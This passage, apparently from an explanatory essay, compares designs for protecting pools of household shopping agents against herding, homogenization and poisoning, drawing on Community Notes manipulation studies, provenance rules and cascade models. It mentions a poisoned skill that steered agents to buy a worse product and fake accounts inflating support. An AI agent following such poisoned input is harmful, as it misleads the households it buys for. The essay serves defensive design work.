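Here k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their average after removing the effects of generosity and viewpoint. The battery claim, with an r̄ of 0.8, would need nine ratings to reach 0.40. A claim with an r̄ of 0.5 would need 36, which a claim about a rarely bought machine might never get. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed the model's other main checks, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

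Relaxing the rule can make it easier for a few accounts to promote notes. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of past ratings, this added 35,945 notes and published the notes that passed under both rules a median of 0.9 hours earlier. But five established accounts could promote 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under X's rules. Suppression became harder, with one account able to remove 5.6% of the notes it targeted instead of 24.4%.

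Attackers can also fake disagreement. Selvam and colleagues simulated accounts that first rated ordinary notes to spread themselves across the viewpoint scale, then all supported the same target note. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The simulation covered only the core formula, not X's other safeguards, and several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

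Suppressing a note may take less planning. According to Laprevotte's summary, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote a note down. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the appeal caused it.

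*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) gives more influence to raters whose past ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, match the algorithm's estimates of quality. This weighting substantially reduced the effect of coordinated attacks in partly simulated data. However, a household with a need that the viewpoint scale doesn't capture could look unreliable.

Nobody appears to have tested bridging on a pool of shopping agents. X places raters on a single scale, which mostly reflects political orientation, and each rater judges many notes. Households differ over pets, noise, floors and budgets, and most would have rated too few vacuum cleaners for a system to place those households on any scale.

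### Protecting each agent's own judgement

Even honest and varied contributors add little information if they have copied one another. A pool could require each agent to record its assessment, and the evidence behind it, before seeing anyone else's. The agent could still use the pool to choose for its household, but only its first assessment would count as its contribution. In the cascade model, this would preserve every household's trial result, including the results of households that then followed the crowd.

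The best evidence for this order comes from research on people. In the news-story experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants relied less on an AI's prediction if they had already formed an impression. An agent may have less independent judgment than a person. If a household has tried neither machine, its agent's first assessment may only repeat the base model's answer, and 100 agents on one model could give much the same assessment. The record therefore has to distinguish assessments based on a home trial from guesses.

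It should also show which claims the agent inherited, so that several paraphrases of one household's trial count once. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a rule that traces each record to its original sources and counts two records as independent only if those sources don't overlap. The same rule would stop a poisoned skill from gaining support through the 27 households that bought B because of it, if each agent had recorded which skill it followed.

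Current systems often can't show where an agent's memories came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents track their evidence, describes provenance for memory as underdeveloped. Fake accounts could also pose as separate sources.

Hiding popularity is simpler, and Hashemi and colleagues tested it on agents in their rerun of Music Lab. Visible counts changed the choices of all 13 models, and sorting the songs by count raised the average divergence by 65% compared with listing them in random order with their counts. So a pool that displays sales figures could at least avoid ranking products by them. The agents saw the counts both when choosing songs to read and when recommending them, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding the counts only at the first step would be enough.

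A pool could also delay sharing purchase counts. In the cascade model with 70% reliable trials, hiding all purchases until 11 households have chosen cuts the risk of a wrong cascade from 16% to about 5%. If two of those 11 purchases are fake purchases of the worse machine, the risk is about 18%, whereas two fakes at the start of a visible sequence make a wrong cascade certain. The drawback is that early households choose without the pool's help, and each has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly.

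### Reserving some choices for exploration

Nobody tries machine C because everyone expects it to be worse than A, and independent judgement won't help with that. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows how an operator can get such products tested without paying anyone. The operator sees every result but tells each customer only which option to choose.

Suppose product A is equally likely to be worth 90 or 50 points to every household, and product C is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. The first household buys A, because it expects 70 points from A and 60 from C. If A turns out to be worth 90 and the pool publishes this, nobody will ever try C, even though it has a 50% chance of being worth 100.

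Now suppose the pool publishes only recommendations. It always recommends C to the second household if A was worth 50, and does so a third of the time if A was worth 90. If the second household is told to buy C, it knows the odds are three to one that A was worth 50. Its estimate of A's value is therefore (3 × 50 + 90) / 4 = 60 points, the same as for C, so it has no reason to refuse. If C turns out to be worth 100, every later household benefits.

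The method requires hiding the pool's evidence, which conflicts with showing where each claim came from. It also sends some households to C when the operator knows that A is probably the better choice for them, and a personal agent that acts only for its user might object. In a more open version, the operator would invite a few randomly chosen households to try C and offer them a free return.

Either version would need protection from sellers. If every new product gets a few trial buyers, the maker of B could keep relisting the same machine under new names, so the pool would have to limit trials per manufacturer. It would also have to record how satisfied households were after using the machine.

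### How the designs compare

The table shows the likely effect of each design and the kind of evidence for it. "Tested elsewhere" covers experiments with people and data from systems other than agent pools.

| Design | Herding | Homogenization | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep preferences with the user | Only argued: agents can still copy shared lessons | Only argued: ties choices to each home's needs | Only argued: false facts still spread |
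| Require independent support | Only argued: helps if copies don't count | Only argued: may exclude rare needs | Tested on agents: stopped 25 of 25 attacks in a small pilot |
| Make identities costly and invite raters at random | Only argued: little effect on honest copying | Only argued: small samples may miss rare needs | Only argued: raises the estimated cost of an attack |
| Require agreement across groups | Only argued: copying can continue within groups | Only argued: may withhold what a minority needs | Tested elsewhere: under ten ratings could push some weak notes through |
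| Record the agent's own view first | Tested elsewhere: people gave an AI's prediction less weight | Only argued: less help if agents share a base model | Only argued: fake accounts can invent a first view |
| Mark inherited claims | Only argued: copies stop counting as evidence | Only argued: little direct effect | Only argued: a repeated false claim counts once |
| Hide or delay counts | Tested on agents: visible counts distorted choices | Tested elsewhere: people's downloads were less concentrated without counts | Only argued: weakens early fake purchases |
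| Reserve choices for exploration | Only argued: produces evidence on neglected products | Only argued: adds some variety | Only argued: sellers may compete for trial buyers |
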